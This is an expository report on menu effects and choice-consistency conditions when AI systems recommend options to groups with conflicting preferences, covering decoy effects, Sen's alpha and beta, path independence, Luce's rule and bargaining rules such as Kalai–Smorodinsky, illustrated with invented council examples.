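# Menu effects and choice consistency when AI systems arbitrate between groups

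## What an AI arbiter does and how a menu can sway it

An AI arbiter is an AI system that recommends one option to people who want different things. It chooses from a menu, the set of options available at the time. Ideally its recommendation would depend only on the merits of the options and what the people want, but it may also depend on which other options are on the menu. Psychologists and economists have studied this effect in shoppers, voters and bargainers for decades. It is a newer question whether an AI system's recommendation changes when somebody adds or removes an option that nobody would pick, and whether such a change means something has gone wrong.

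Suppose a town council has money for one project, and two groups of residents have a claim on it. Families with young children want a playground, and older residents want a minibus to the clinic. Plan A pays for a large playground and runs the minibus one day a week, while plan B pays for a smaller playground and runs the minibus three days a week. Each group scores each plan from 0 to 100. The families give A 90 and B 60, and the older residents give A 40 and B 60. The council asks an AI system which plan to choose, and it recommends B. An official then adds plan D, a version of A with cheaper equipment and a minibus once a fortnight. The families score D 80 and the older residents score it 30, so both groups prefer A to D. When the council asks again, the system recommends A.

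Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, and nobody wants D. This kind of change, in which the choice between two options depends on whether a third is present, is a menu effect.

### Several parties and no agreed rule

In this report, arbitration means giving a single recommendation or shortlist to several parties who have conflicting preferences and have not agreed on a rule for turning those preferences into a result. The arbiter may be a person, a formula or an AI system. Its output may be only advice, whereas in law an arbitrator is a private judge whose decision binds the parties.

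The council's problem is hard because it has no rule for choosing between the plans. Under the additive rule, which picks the option with the highest total rating, plan A wins by 130 to 120. Under the Least Misery rule, which picks the option whose lowest rating is highest, plan B wins by 60 to 40. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) gives the example of two people choosing a restaurant, where one place yields the most combined satisfaction and another is better for whichever of them is less satisfied. Their ratings don't determine which consideration should take priority. The council could therefore defend either plan, but it would find it much harder to defend choosing B on Monday and A on Tuesday because of D.

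AI systems already do this kind of work, though mostly in minor matters. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) presented the chatbot as an aid to group decisions, such as finding a restaurant to suit everyone's tastes, and as "an impartial referee" in a friendly debate. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* gives 9 July 2026 as the date the company starts winding the feature down.

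The legal profession's use of AI arbiters is more formal, but not yet more frequent. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a tool for two-party construction disputes argued only in writing. The service has since opened to commercial cases, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator*. Both sides must opt in. The software summarises the case, analyses the issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator then revises and issues. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's note, reported that the tool had not yet led to an award as of March 2026. Contract and statute also supply much of the rule that the council lacks, so this is only partly arbitration in the looser sense.

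The closest example to the council's case is a research exercise in participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025) had language models choose which projects to fund in 24 such problems. One version added the constraint that certain projects could not go ahead together.

Unlike an arbiter, a mediator leaves the decision to the parties. But a mediator who proposes deals helps shape the menu they choose from. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested AI mediators on people in a dispute and found that the AI mediators proposed trade-offs more often than novice human mediators did.

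### Three ways an added plan can shift the choice

The vocabulary for menu effects comes from marketing. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) described products by two attributes, such as the price and quality of a six-pack of beer. A *decoy* is an option that someone adds to a menu to shift the choice between the others. Choosers seldom or never take the decoy itself. The *target* is the option the decoy is meant to help, and the *competitor* is the target's rival. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

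In arbitration, the two attributes are the satisfaction of the two groups. An arbiter who trades the families' score against the older residents' score is weighing different people's interests, unlike a shopper who weighs their own concerns about price and quality. If A dominates D, no group prefers D to A and at least one prefers A, so the groups have no reason to argue over those two options.

Here are the council's plans again, with two more that an official might add.

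| Plan | Families | Older residents | Place on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | Highest total |
| B | 60 | 60 | Highest minimum |
| D | 80 | 30 | Worse than A for both groups |
| E | 100 | 10 | An extreme that puts A in the middle |
| N | 62 | 58 | Nearly the same as B |

Neither the additive rule nor the Least Misery rule would select D, E or N. Suppose also that the AI system varies from run to run, as language models commonly do, and that over 100 runs with only A and B on the menu it recommends B 60 times and A 40 times. (These figures, and those that follow, are invented to show the shape of each effect.)

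**The attraction effect** is the target's gain when someone adds an option that the target dominates and the competitor does not. Plan D is such an option because A beats it on both scores, while B beats it only with the older residents. If the system now recommends A 55 times, B 43 times and D twice, adding D has helped A even though the system rarely recommends D.

Huber and colleagues discussed several ways this could happen, and two apply easily to an AI arbiter. The first depends on the range of scores. With only A and B on the menu, the older residents' scores span 20 points, and B's advantage is all 20. Adding plan D widens the span to 30, which makes the same advantage look smaller. The second depends on how preferences are counted. Suppose the system compares plans two at a time and gives a plan one point whenever a group prefers it. With only A and B, each plan gets one point. Adding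 D gives A two more points, since both groups prefer A to D, but gives B only one more, so A leads three to two. This is a reasonable way to count preferences, so not every menu effect should be treated as a malfunction.

The **compromise effect** is the gain an option makes when adding a more extreme option puts it in the middle. Simonson (1989) proposed it in *Choice Based on Reasons*. Plan E favours the families more than A does, so adding it puts A between E and B on both scores. The system might then recommend A 47 times, B 45 times and E 8 times. The gain is relative to B. A's own share could rise or fall, because E may also draw some choices away from A.

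In the compromise effect, "compromise" refers to the middle position on the menu, not to a fair settlement between the groups. Here the effect works against Plan B, which gives both groups the same score. Simonson's reasoning suggests why an arbiter might be prone to the effect. Someone who must answer to others without knowing what they value can choose the middle option to limit the possible error. An arbiter has to answer to every party and usually knows little about how each would weigh its own loss against the others' gains.

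In **the similarity effect**, by contrast, a new option takes choices mainly from the options most like it. Plan N gives each group almost exactly what B gives it. If N takes half of B's recommendations and none of A's, the count becomes 40 for A, 30 for B and 30 for N. A council that adopts the most frequent recommendation then switches from B to A, even though 60 of the 100 runs still favoured B or N. The extreme case is a *clone*, an added option that is identical to one already on the menu or so close that the difference hardly matters.

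Closeness alone predicts little about whether a plan helps or hurts the one it is close to. Plan D is close to A but plainly worse, which helps A. Plan N hurts B because the two are close and equally good.

*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a notation that separates the three effects. The appeal of option *j* on menu *S* is *u*ⱼ(*S*), and the probability of choosing *j* is exp(*u*ⱼ(*S*)) divided by the sum of exp(*u*ₖ(*S*)) over every option *k* on the menu. The appeal is the sum of *v*ⱼ(∅), which depends only on *j*, a term for each other option on the menu, a term for each pair of other options, and so on.

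- Attraction towards A is a positive term for one other option, *v*_A({D}) > 0.
- Similarity is a negative term for one other option, *v*_B({N}) < 0.
- Compromise is a positive term for a pair, *v*_A({B, E}) > 0, since A can only be in the middle if there is a plan on each side of it.

In the invented figures, the move from 40:60 to 55:43 corresponds to a *v*_A({D}) of about 0.65, assuming that D leaves B's appeal alone.

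### Three conditions with one name

If a recommendation should not depend on D, it should satisfy a condition that rules out that dependence. The usual candidate is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but several different conditions share that name, and an arbiter can meet one while failing another.

Kenneth Arrow's version concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking, and it is one of the premises of his impossibility theorem. It requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, that the social comparison of two alternatives "is fixed by individual preferences among just this pair". The menu stays the same and people's rankings vary. Suppose A, B and D are always available, and the older residents come to prefer D to A, while still preferring B to both. Nobody's ranking of A against B has changed, so Arrow's condition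 forbids any change in how the rule ranks them. Arrow himself confused the matter by illustrating the condition with an election in which a candidate dies, which changes the menu.

John Nash's version, from his work on bargaining, keeps preferences fixed and varies the menu. If the arbiter picks A from a large menu, and somebody then strikes out options other than A, the arbiter must still pick A. In symbols, with *C*(*S*) for the option chosen from menu *S*: if *T* is a part of *S* and *C*(*S*) is in *T*, then *C*(*T*) = *C*(*S*). The council's AI system breaks this condition. It chose A from {A, B, D}, and without D it chooses B. Had it chosen D itself, there would have been no breach, since Nash's condition leaves an arbiter free to prefer a newcomer. (Amartya Sen's properties alpha and beta and the path-independence condition are close relatives.)

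The psychologist Duncan Luce's version requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) uses the standard form, in which each option *i* has a fixed positive strength *v*ᵢ and its probability is *v*ᵢ divided by the total strength of everything on the menu. If A has a strength of 2 and B has a strength of 3, the ratio of their probabilities is 2:3 on every menu that contains both.

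Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2020), in *Deviations of rational choice*, call Luce's condition the strongest form of IIA and *regularity* the weakest. Regularity requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. The invented attraction example breaks both conditions, because A's share rises from 40 to 55. The similarity example breaks only Luce's condition, because the ratio of A to B changes from 2:3 to 4:3 but no existing plan's share rises.

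It is also unclear whether an arbiter should satisfy Luce's condition. Under the condition, adding an exact copy of B, also with strength 3, lowers A's probability from 40% to 25%, so the families lose ground only because somebody listed the rival plan twice. If the two copies instead split B's 60%, A keeps its 40% and becomes the most frequent recommendation, but the ratio of A to B changes, which violates the condition. Transport researchers call this the red bus / blue bus problem, after an example in which a second bus service differs from the first only in its color.

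A decoy test changes the menu while keeping the parties' scores fixed, so it can directly test Nash's condition and Luce's, but not Arrow's. To test Arrow's directly, an experimenter would have to keep D on the menu and change what people think of it. Testing Nash's condition requires a definite choice from each menu, while testing Luce's requires choice probabilities, or enough repeated runs to estimate them.

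Repeated runs are necessary in either case. An arbiter that splits 40:60 will give different answers in 48 of every 100 pairs of runs on an *unchanged* menu (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), so the council's two consultations alone cannot show whether D affected the choice. Rajput and colleagues note that the order and wording of options can also sway language models. If either varies along with the menu, the test cannot show which change affected the result.

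### Who writes the menu

Huber and colleagues concluded from the attraction effect that a firm can sometimes make a product line more profitable by adding an item that virtually nobody buys. Similarly, if an arbiter is open to the attraction effect, a group that wants plan A can help it by submitting D, a deliberately inferior proposal that doesn't need to win. The group doesn't have to improve A or persuade the older residents. An opponent of B could instead submit N and present it as a friendly amendment.

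The official who decides which proposals reach the arbiter has the same power, and sometimes the AI system does too. The Habermas Machine, for instance, writes candidate statements and then selects one for a group. Its list of candidates can bias the outcome even if nobody intends it to.

Adding a plan to the menu can lead to unfair treatment even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a second town has the same two groups, the same scores for A and B, and the same budget, but its officials did not draft a plan D. Its older residents get three days of minibus service, while those in the first town get one. If the older residents of the first town ask why, their council can only cite a rejected plan that they also thought was worse, because their needs and the strength of their claim are no different. A changed recommendation may be justified when an added plan provides new information,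 such as about costs, but plan D, as described, provides none about A or B.

The losing side may also have no way to find out. In the American Arbitration Association's procedure, the parties check the AI-generated summaries of their case but never see the draft award. If an alternative outcome that the software had considered and dropped influenced the draft, only the human arbitrator would be in a position to notice.

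## Property alpha, property beta and path independence

The older residents base their complaint about plan D on the fact that the arbiter recommended A when D was on the menu and B when it wasn't. Economists have three standard conditions for comparing choices across menus. Property alpha applies when options come off a menu, and property beta applies to tied options when a menu grows. Path independence applies when an arbiter chooses in rounds.

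A menu *S* is a finite, nonempty list of options, and *C*(*S*) is the set of options the arbiter returns from it. This set always has at least one member, and it has several if the arbiter reports a tie or a shortlist. "*x* ∈ *S*" means that *x* is on menu *S*, "*S* ⊆ *T*" means that everything on *S* is also on *T*, and *S* ∪ *T* is the menu of everything on either. The parties' scores stay fixed, and only the menu changes.

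### Alpha and the middle of the list

The statistician Herman Chernoff proposed a version of alpha in 1954, and the economist Amartya Sen gave it that name in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. Gray, in *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference*, writes it in this form:

> If *x* ∈ *S* ⊆ *T* and *x* ∈ *C*(*T*), then *x* ∈ *C*(*S*).

Under property alpha, if an arbiter chooses an option from a menu, it must also choose that option from any smaller menu that contains it and is drawn from the first. In Sen's example, a Pakistani who is world champion in a sport must also be champion of Pakistan.

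Suppose a committee setting a local tax hands the decision to an arbiter that recommends the middle level on a list, or the lower of the two middle levels if the list has an even number. From 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, it picks 30. If somebody removes 40 and 50, it picks 20, which violates property alpha because 30 was chosen from the longer list and is still available.

A member who wants a higher tax can also exploit the same weakness by proposing levels that nobody would accept. Adding 60 and 70 to the original five levels moves the recommendation from 30 to 40.

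The middle of the list is easy to confuse with the middle of what people want. An arbiter could instead ask every resident for a preferred level and recommend the listed level closest to the median answer. If the median answer is 30, this arbiter picks 30 from both lists. This method satisfies alpha because the distance between a level and the median answer doesn't depend on which other levels are available.

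Gaertner and Xu (1999), in *On rationalizability of choice functions*, studied choosers who take the median option, and noted that they violate most of the standard conditions for both shrinking and growing menus. Gaertner and Xu also found a set of conditions that completely describes this behaviour, and suggested outside reference points that might explain why someone would choose this way.

### Choosing in rounds

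A council with two hundred proposals might ask its AI system to shortlist them in batches and then choose among the survivors. Path independence requires that the batches make no difference. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, provided several axiomatic versions of the idea, and its usual formula is:

> *C*(*S* ∪ *T*) = *C*(*C*(*S*) ∪ *C*(*T*)).

On the left-hand side, the arbiter chooses once from the whole menu. On the right-hand side, it chooses from each part of the menu, pools the results and chooses again.

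The middle-of-the-list arbiter, which takes the lower of any two options, badly violates path independence. From tax levels of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, it picks 30. If it first reduces 10, 20 and 30 to 20, and then chooses among 20, 40 and 50, it picks 40. If it also reduces 40 and 50 to 40 before the final round, it picks 20 over 40. A knockout in which each new level meets the previous winner ends at 10. So an official who controls the rounds can obtain any level except 50 without adding or deleting options.

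The route to 40 reduced only one part of the list before the final choice, whereas the formula reduces both, but the two versions are equivalent. If the formula holds, then setting *T* equal to *S* gives *C*(*S*) = *C*(*C*(*S*)), so choosing again from a shortlist does not change it. It follows that *C*(*C*(*S*) ∪ *T*) = *C*(*C*(*S*) ∪ *C*(*T*)) = *C*(*S* ∪ *T*). Conversely, if an arbiter can reduce one part without changing the result, it can then reduce the other part too.

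### Beta and the shortlist of undominated options

Beta concerns options that the arbiter treats as equals:

> If *x* and *y* are both in *C*(*S*), and *S* ⊆ *T*, then *x* ∈ *C*(*T*) if and only if *y* ∈ *C*(*T*).

If Pakistan has two joint champions and one of them is a champion of the world, the other must be one as well.

Suppose an arbiter refuses to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. It returns every undominated option, meaning every option for which the menu has no alternative that is at least as good for both groups and better for one. Each option is a pair of scores, one for each group. From (7,4) and (5,5), the arbiter returns both, since each group prefers a different one. If (6,6) is added, both groups prefer it to (5,5), so (5,5) drops out. The first group still prefers (7,4) to (6,6), so (7,4) stays. This violates beta because the arbiter chose both (7,4) and (5,5)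 from the smaller menu but kept only (7,4) when the menu grew.

The arbiter did nothing obviously wrong. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, defend this kind of choice with an example. One outcome is equal but gives everyone little, while another is unequal but has a high total, and a society might reasonably keep both under consideration. Then a new equal outcome becomes possible, which is better for everybody than the old equal one but still has a lower total than the unequal one. The three outcomes could have scores of (5,5), (9,4) and (6,6), for example. Nakada and Nakamura think the natural response is to keep the unequal outcome and replace the old equal one with the new one, which beta forbids. They observe that most critics of these conditions have objected to alpha instead, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining rule is one product of that criticism.

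The undominated-options arbiter does satisfy alpha. If nothing on a large menu dominates an option, nothing on a smaller menu can.

It also satisfies path independence. An option that nothing on the whole menu dominates survives the first round, by alpha, and survives the second for the same reason. Choosing in rounds also never keeps an option that the arbiter would have excluded from the whole menu. Suppose *y* dominates *x*. Either *y* survives its own first round, or some option that survives that round dominates *y* and therefore *x* too. In both cases, the second round includes an option that dominates *x*, so *x* is excluded. In the example, the arbiter can first consider (7,4) and (5,5) and keep both. When (6,6) joins them in the next round, the arbiter drops (5,5), just as it would have in a single round.

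Readers may find a slightly different condition also called beta. Nakada and Nakamura use the *dual Chernoff axiom*, which requires that if the arbiter's choices from a larger menu *T* include anything in *S*, they also include everything in *C*(*S*). This is equivalent to beta if the arbiter satisfies alpha, but not otherwise. The middle-of-the-list arbiter can't break beta because it never returns two levels together, but it breaks the dual Chernoff axiom because it picks 30 from the full list and 20 from the short one.

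### When a single ranking explains every choice

Alpha and beta matter as a pair because an arbiter satisfies both if and only if it always returns whatever ranks highest on the menu under a single complete and transitive ranking of the options. *Complete* means the ranking covers every pair of options, possibly as a tie. *Transitive* means that if *x* ranks at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, then *x* ranks at least as high as *z*. Nakada and Nakamura credit the finite version of this theorem to Kenneth Arrow's 1959 work. They also prove a version for bargaining problems with infinitely many outcomes, for which they have to assume efficiency and continuity as well.

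Choosing the top-ranked options from each menu satisfies both conditions. An option that ranks at least as high as everything on *T* also ranks at least as high as everything on the smaller menu *S*, so alpha holds. Two options that share the top place on *S* are tied with each other, so if one is at the top of *T*, the other is too, and beta holds.

The proof that the conditions yield a ranking starts with the arbiter's choices from pairs. Option *x* ranks at least as high as *y* whenever the arbiter returns *x* from {*x*, *y*}, alone or together with *y*. This ranking is complete because the arbiter always returns at least one option.

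- **The ranking predicts every choice.** If the arbiter returns *x* from *S*, then by alpha it also returns *x* from every pair of *x* and another option on *S*, so *x* is at the top. For the converse, suppose *x* is at the top of *S*, and let *z* be any option the arbiter returns from *S*. The arbiter returns *x* from {*x*, *z*} because *x* is at the top, and returns *z* from the same pair by alpha. It treats the two as joint choices there, so by beta it must return *x* from *S* along with *z*.
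- **The ranking is transitive.** Suppose *x* ranks at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*. The arbiter must return something from {*x*, *y*, *z*}. If it returns *z*, then alpha makes *z* a joint choice with *y* from {*y*, *z*}, and beta brings in *y*. If it returns *y*, the same argument on {*x*, *y*} brings in *x*. So it returns *x* in every case, and by alpha it returns *x* from {*x*, *z*}.

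Nakada and Nakamura combine the two conditions into one, which they call Arrow's choice axiom. When the menu shrinks and at least one originally chosen option remains, the new choice must be exactly the originally chosen options that remain. This axiom is different from the Arrow condition behind the impossibility theorem.

The theorem also explains why the undominated-options arbiter fails beta. Given (7,4) and (5,5), or (7,4) and (6,6), the arbiter returns both options, but it always chooses (6,6) over (5,5). If the first two results were ties, (5,5) and (6,6) would also have to be tied. The arbiter instead treats (7,4) as incomparable with the other two, which a complete ranking does not allow.

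None of this makes the ranking fair. An arbiter that ranked the council's plans by the families' scores alone would satisfy alpha and beta on every menu. (Sen himself came to doubt that choices could count as consistent or inconsistent without some outside standard, as Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, explains.)

### Options that nobody picks

Path independence implies alpha. Suppose the arbiter chooses *x* from *T*, and *x* is also on the smaller menu *S*. *T* can be divided into *S* and the remaining options. By path independence, any option chosen from *T* must also be chosen from whichever of these two parts contains it. Since *x* is in *S*, *x* ∈ *C*(*S*). Path independence doesn't imply beta, as the undominated-options arbiter shows.

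What path independence adds to alpha is a guarantee about options like plan D:

> If *C*(*T*) ⊆ *S* ⊆ *T*, then *C*(*S*) = *C*(*T*).

Under this condition, removing options the arbiter didn't choose leaves its recommendation unchanged, whether it returned one option or several. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009) use a condition of this kind in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, modelled on alpha but applied to the whole set of chosen options at once. They were looking for an alternative to the standard consistency conditions, which lead to impossibility results when groups choose.

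Path independence is equivalent to alpha plus this guarantee. Suppose path independence holds and *S* is a subset of *T* that contains everything the arbiter chooses from *T*. Reducing *T* to its winners before pooling it with *S* doesn't change the result, so *C*(*T*) = *C*(*S* ∪ *C*(*T*)). This equals *C*(*S*), because *S* already contains the winners. Conversely, suppose alpha and the guarantee hold, and let *S* and *T* be any two menus. By alpha, everything the arbiter would choose from *S* ∪ *T* survives the first round. That round therefore eliminates only options the arbiter wouldn't have chosen from *S* ∪ *T*, and by the guarantee, removing them doesn't change the result.

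Alpha alone does not ensure that two plans chosen together from a shortlist will both be kept or both be dropped when another plan is added. Suppose four groups are choosing among plans P, Q and R, and the arbiter returns every plan that no other listed plan beats by a majority of the groups. Two groups rank the plans P, R, Q, the third ranks them Q, P, R, and the fourth ranks them R, Q, P. P and Q tie at two groups each, while P beats R and R beats Q, both by three to one. When only P and Q are listed, the arbiter returns both. When R is also listed, it returns only P, since R beats Q and P beats R.

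Nobody would have adopted R, but adding it to the menu removed Q from the shortlist. Alpha still holds, because P is chosen from every menu that contains it. A supporter of P who understood the procedure would have good reason to propose R.

An arbiter that shortlists each group's favourite doesn't have this problem. A group's favourite on the whole menu is also its favourite on any part that contains it, and remains its favourite among the first-round winners, so the method is path independent. But it can leave compromises off the shortlist. The second group nominates (6,6) when the menu is (9,1) and (6,6), and the first group nominates it when the menu is (6,6) and (1,9). When all three options are on the menu, each group nominates its own extreme, so (6,6) is not shortlisted.

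That result violates another of Sen's conditions, *gamma*, which requires an option chosen from each of two menus to be among those chosen from the combined menu. Brandt and Harrenstein note that an arbiter satisfies both alpha and gamma exactly when all its choices follow from comparing options in pairs. An arbiter may therefore be unaffected by unchosen options and still make choices that don't follow from any set of pairwise comparisons.

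### Arbiters that give one answer

Property beta applies only when an arbiter returns two or more options from the same menu. Many AI arbiters always name exactly one option, so they satisfy beta whatever they choose.

When the arbiter always gives one answer, alpha and path independence are equivalent. The proof that path independence implies alpha is unchanged. For the converse, let *x* be the choice from *S* ∪ *T*. Since *x* is in *S* or *T*, by alpha it is chosen from any part that contains it, so it reaches the second round. The second-round menu contains *x* and only options from *S* ∪ *T*, so by alpha the arbiter picks *x* again. Both conditions are equivalent to Nash's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Beta holds automatically, so the ranking theorem also applies, and an arbiter that satisfies alpha chooses by a fixed ranking without ties.

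With three options there are four menus of two or more, and 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to pick one option from each. Six of these patterns satisfy alpha, one for each possible ranking, so a system that chose at random from every menu would pass a complete three-option test one time in four. With four options there are 20,736 patterns and 24 rankings, and the chance of passing by luck falls to one in 864. The council's comparison of {A, B} with {A, B, D} is much weaker evidence, since a random chooser would pass it two times in three.

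Complete tests grow quickly with the number of options. Gray writes that recovering a preference relation requires "an exhaustive search of all choice situations", and ten options give 1,013 menus of two or more. In practice, a tester is more likely to find a violation than to show that none exists.

### What the AI must be free to answer

Testing an AI system for beta therefore requires letting it report a tie or return a shortlist, rather than forcing it to name one option.

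Requiring one answer can also make a tie look like inconsistency. Suppose an arbiter considers A and B equally good and D worse than either. If it has to name one plan, it might by chance choose B from a menu of A and B, then A when D is added. These choices violate alpha even though they come from a consistent ranking with a tie at the top. The apparent violation disappears if the arbiter can report the tie, or if it uses the same tie-breaking order for every menu.

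Asking for a fixed number of options can also make a system violate beta even when it follows one ranking throughout. Suppose the tester always asks for the best two plans, and the system ranks three plans *x*, *z*, *y* from best to worst. From *x* and *y* it returns both. When *z* joins the menu, it returns *x* and *z*, which violates beta because it keeps *x* but drops *y*. In a fair test, the tester asks for every option that the system ranks at least as high as all the others, however many there are.

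A system that always returned the whole menu would satisfy alpha, beta and path independence, but it would be useless to a council that can fund only one project. A tester who lets the system return a shortlist should therefore report how long each shortlist was.

### Systems that vary between runs

For an AI system that varies between runs, a tester needs versions of these conditions for probabilities. Write *P*(*x*, *S*) for the probability that the arbiter picks *x* from menu *S*. Regularity is then the natural counterpart of alpha:

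> If *x* ∈ *S* ⊆ *T*, then *P*(*x*, *T*) ≤ *P*(*x*, *S*).

Regularity requires that adding options never raise the probability of an option that was already there. If every probability is 0 or 1, regularity is equivalent to alpha for an arbiter that gives one answer. *Contraction Consistent Stochastic Choice Correspondence* (Dasgupta, 2009) gives a more general condition that covers alpha, beta and regularity, for choosers whose choices vary and may include several options at once.

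A system can satisfy regularity and still be quite inconsistent between runs. The council's system might have produced its 40:60 split between A and B by applying the additive rule in 40 runs and the Least Misery rule in 60. Plan D affects neither rule's choice, so adding it wouldn't change the split. More generally, suppose each run draws one ranking at random from a fixed set of rankings and picks the top option. In any run, a new option either takes first place or leaves the winner unchanged, so no existing option can gain. When A's share rises from 40 to 55, random switching between fixed rankings can't explain it. The added plan must have changed how the system compares A with B, or how often it uses each rule.

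Luce's ratio rule is stricter:

> *P*(*x*, *S*) / *P*(*y*, *S*) = *P*(*x*, *T*) / *P*(*y*, *T*) whenever *x* and *y* are on both menus and all four probabilities are above zero.

If every option has some chance on every menu, the ratio rule implies the fixed strengths that usually define Luce's model. Each option's strength can be set to its probability on the full list. On any smaller menu, the ratios must be the same and the probabilities must still add up to one, so each probability is the option's strength divided by the total strength on that menu. Adding an option raises the total, so every existing option's probability falls. Luce's rule therefore implies regularity, though some choice rules that satisfy regularity violate Luce's rule.

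The effects that psychologists have found in people break different conditions. As the examples with plans D and N showed, the attraction effect breaks both regularity and Luce's rule whenever the target's share rises, while the similarity effect breaks only Luce's rule. Simonson's compromise effect always breaks Luce's rule, because the middle option's share rises relative to its rival's. It breaks regularity only if the middle option's own share rises, as A's did when plan E was added to the menu.

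A system whose recommendations vary can also satisfy regularity while the council's choices based on them violate alpha. Adding plan N raised no existing plan's share of the recommendations, but A replaced B as the most frequent one. A council that follows the most frequent recommendation therefore chooses A from the large menu but B from the small one. This couldn't happen under Luce's rule, because the most frequent recommendation would always be the strongest option on the menu.

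An arbiter that follows Luce's rule but chooses afresh in each round is still not path independent. If three plans have equal strength, each has a one-third probability of winning a single choice among all three. If the arbiter first chooses between two of them and then compares the winner with the third, the third plan wins half the time and the others a quarter each. The third plan has an advantage because it has to win only one random choice instead of two. If a council submits proposals in batches, the order of the batches would therefore affect each proposal's chance of winning, even if the AI system showed no attraction, similarity or compromise effect.

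A tester needs about 170 independent runs on each menu to have an 80% chance of detecting a breach of regularity in which an option's true choice rate rises from 40% to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate rises only to 47%, the tester needs close to 800 runs on each menu.

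## Compromise rules that respond to unchosen options and rules that do not

An AI arbiter may follow an explicit rule that its developer built in or the parties requested. Rules are easier to test than language models because they give the same answer on every run. One calculation per menu shows whether an added option changes the choice. Under some well-known rules, an added option changes the choice even though the rule never selects that option.

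### Five rules and one added option

Suppose two groups rate each option by how much better it is for them than having no agreement, so that no agreement is worth (0,0). An arbiter could use the additive rule (highest total) or the Least Misery rule (highest minimum), or one of these three:

- The Nash product rule multiplies the two ratings and picks the option with the highest product.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, divides each group's rating by the best rating that anything on the menu would give that group. It picks the option whose smaller share is largest.
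- The Borda rule uses only rankings. Each voter gives an option one point for every option on the menu that the voter ranks below it, and the option with the most points wins.

Option P gives the groups (7,4) and option Q gives them (5,5). Somebody then adds option R, which gives them (0,9).

| Rule | P (7,4) | Q (5,5) | R (0,9) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, with or without R | 11 | 10 | 9 | P |
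| Nash product, with or without R | 28 | 25 | 0 | P |
| Least Misery, with or without R | 4 | 5 | 0 | Q |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky without R | 7/7 and 4/5, smaller 0.80 | 5/7 and 5/5, smaller 0.71 | – | P |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky with R | 7/7 and 4/9, smaller 0.44 | 5/7 and 5/9, smaller 0.56 | 0/7 and 9/9, smaller 0 | Q |
| Borda without R | 1 | 1 | – | Tie |
| Borda with R | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |

The additive, Nash product and Least Misery rules score each option using only its own ratings. Choosing the highest-scoring option means following a fixed ranking, so these rules satisfy alpha, beta and path independence on every menu.

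The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides each group's result by the best result the menu offers that group. Without R, the second group can get at most 5, and P gives it four fifths of that. Adding R raises the second group's best available result to 9, so P now gives it less than half. Q gives both groups more than half of their best result, so the rule switches from P to Q.

In pairwise choices, P beats Q by 0.80 to 0.71 and R by 0.44 to 0, and Q beats R by 0.56 to 0. P therefore wins a knockout among the three in any order, but a single choice from the full menu gives Q.

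The second group gains from the switch to Q, which a less extreme option than R could also cause. Any option worth nothing to the first group and more than 5.6 to the second would be enough, because P's smaller share falls below 5/7 above that value.

### What the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule offers in return

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has an advantage when the groups' ratings may not be comparable. If the second group had used a scale three times as wide, it would have rated P at 12 and Q at 15. On the menu of P and Q, the additive rule would then switch from P to Q, because Q would have the higher total (20 versus 19). Least Misery would switch from Q to P, because P's lowest rating would be higher (7 versus 5). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would still choose P, because tripling all of a group's ratings leaves its shares unchanged.

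The Nash product has the same advantage without depending on the menu. Nakada and Nakamura build on a classical result for bargaining over a continuous range of outcomes, which shows that the Nash product is the only rule that is unaffected by such changes of scale, treats the groups alike, satisfies Arrow's choice axiom, and meets conditions of efficiency and continuity. But it needs a meaningful zero, because it multiplies the groups' gains over having no agreement. If having no agreement were worth 3 to the second group, the gains would be (7,1) for P and (5,2) for Q, and the product rule would choose Q by 10 to 7.

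Defenders of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule think a fair compromise should depend on what each group could have hoped for. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) notes that people sometimes describe the rule as minimising each player's relative concession. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to this rule than to the Nash product.

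*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* warns that the rule can produce a very small overall gain when much larger ones are possible. From a menu of (100,1) and (20,2), the rule chooses (100,1), because its smaller share is 0.5 and that of (20,2) is 0.2. If (0,10) is added, the smaller shares become 0.1 and 0.2, and the rule chooses (20,2). Adding an option that isn't chosen therefore makes the first group lose 80 points and the second gain one.

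The rule also loses part of its original appeal when the menu is a short list. Kalai and Smorodinsky wanted new options not to hurt a group as long as the other group's best available result stayed the same. Nagahisa and Tanaka (2002), in *Kalai-Smorodinsky解の公理化*, extended the rule to finite menus and found that it no longer guarantees this. For example, the rule picks (1,2) from (3,0), (0,3) and (1,2). Adding (1.5,1.5) changes neither group's best result, but the rule then picks the new option, and the second group's result drops from 2 to 1.5.

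### Why a dominated option cannot move the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice

Suppose A is on the menu and somebody adds D, which A dominates. No group rates D above A, so each group's best available result, the denominator of its share, stays the same. Every existing option therefore keeps the same smaller share. D's smaller share can't exceed A's, so D can't overtake the previous winner.

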